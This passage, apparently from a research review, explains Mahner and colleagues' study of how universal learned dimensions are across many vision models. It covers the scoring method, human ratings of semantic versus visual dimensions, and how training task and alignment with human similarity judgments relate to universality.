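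Mahner and colleagues scored each dimension's universality by pairing its model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model, then averaging the squared cosine similarity between the dimension and its 161 partners. For example, if a dimension loads equally on a terrier and a poodle and on nothing else, and its partner loads only on the terrier, their squared cosine similarity is 0.5. Even unrelated lists of non-negative numbers have some similarity, so they used shuffled photographs to correct the scores, making 0 the level of agreement expected by chance.

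The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Independent runs on the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, which provides a baseline for the tool. The joint autoencoder has no such baseline. Even the most universal dimensions scored well below the agreement that could be expected if all the models were the same. Untrained networks scored near zero.

### Categories recur more than appearances

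Mahner and colleagues showed online workers the 64 photographs with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The workers said whether the photographs shared an object or concept (semantic), an appearance such as a colour or texture (visual), both or neither. They saw no common theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. They judged 80 percent of the most universal dimensions to be semantic or both. The share of purely visual dimensions hardly changed with universality.

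A second analysis used all the photographs instead of only the top 64, which avoids Gale and colleagues' objection to top images. If a dimension represents categories, the 12 photographs of each category should have similar loadings. Differences between categories accounted for about 78 percent of the variance in loadings in the most universal tenth of the dimensions, compared with about 29 percent in the least universal tenth.

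This is good evidence that vision models are more alike in how they represent categories than in how they represent the appearance of individual photographs. Mehrer and colleagues found the same for retrained copies of small networks. But 50 dimensions are too few for each of the 1,854 categories to have its own. A typical semantic dimension covers a broad group such as animals or food, so two models could share it and still differ in how they separate dogs from cats.

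Universal dimensions also weren't more important than dimensions specific to one model. Removing either kind damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about equally (the correlation between universality and damage was 0.01). Thasarathan and colleagues, by contrast, had found a correlation of 0.63 between how often a concept was active in all three models and how much it contributed to the reconstruction. The methods differ in several ways, but part of that correlation probably comes from frequency. A concept that is active on more photographs has more chances to be active in all three models, and it also tends to have a higher average activation, which determines its contribution.

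### What predicts universality

Mahner and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's average universality and its size or accuracy. Architecture also had no statistically significant effect on it among 64 models trained on ImageNet's labels, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. They conclude that no single design choice explains universality.

The training task did matter among 25 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. All 25 scored low compared with the full collection. Universality also depends on which models are in the collection, and Mahner and colleagues note that theirs favours models suited to tasks that people find useful. Such tasks often require distinguishing object categories, which may help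 explain why categories recur.

Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Some of this could come from models that represent objects poorly and would therefore score low on all three measures. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids that problem. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted the human choice 42 percent of the time and the more specific half 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The difference between the halves was statistically significant, but neither predicted people's choices well.

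Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further on human similarity judgments, and found that universality rose in eight of them. Comparing each model with an earlier version of itself is more informative than a correlation across models. Learning to group objects as people do seems to have made these models more similar to other vision models too.
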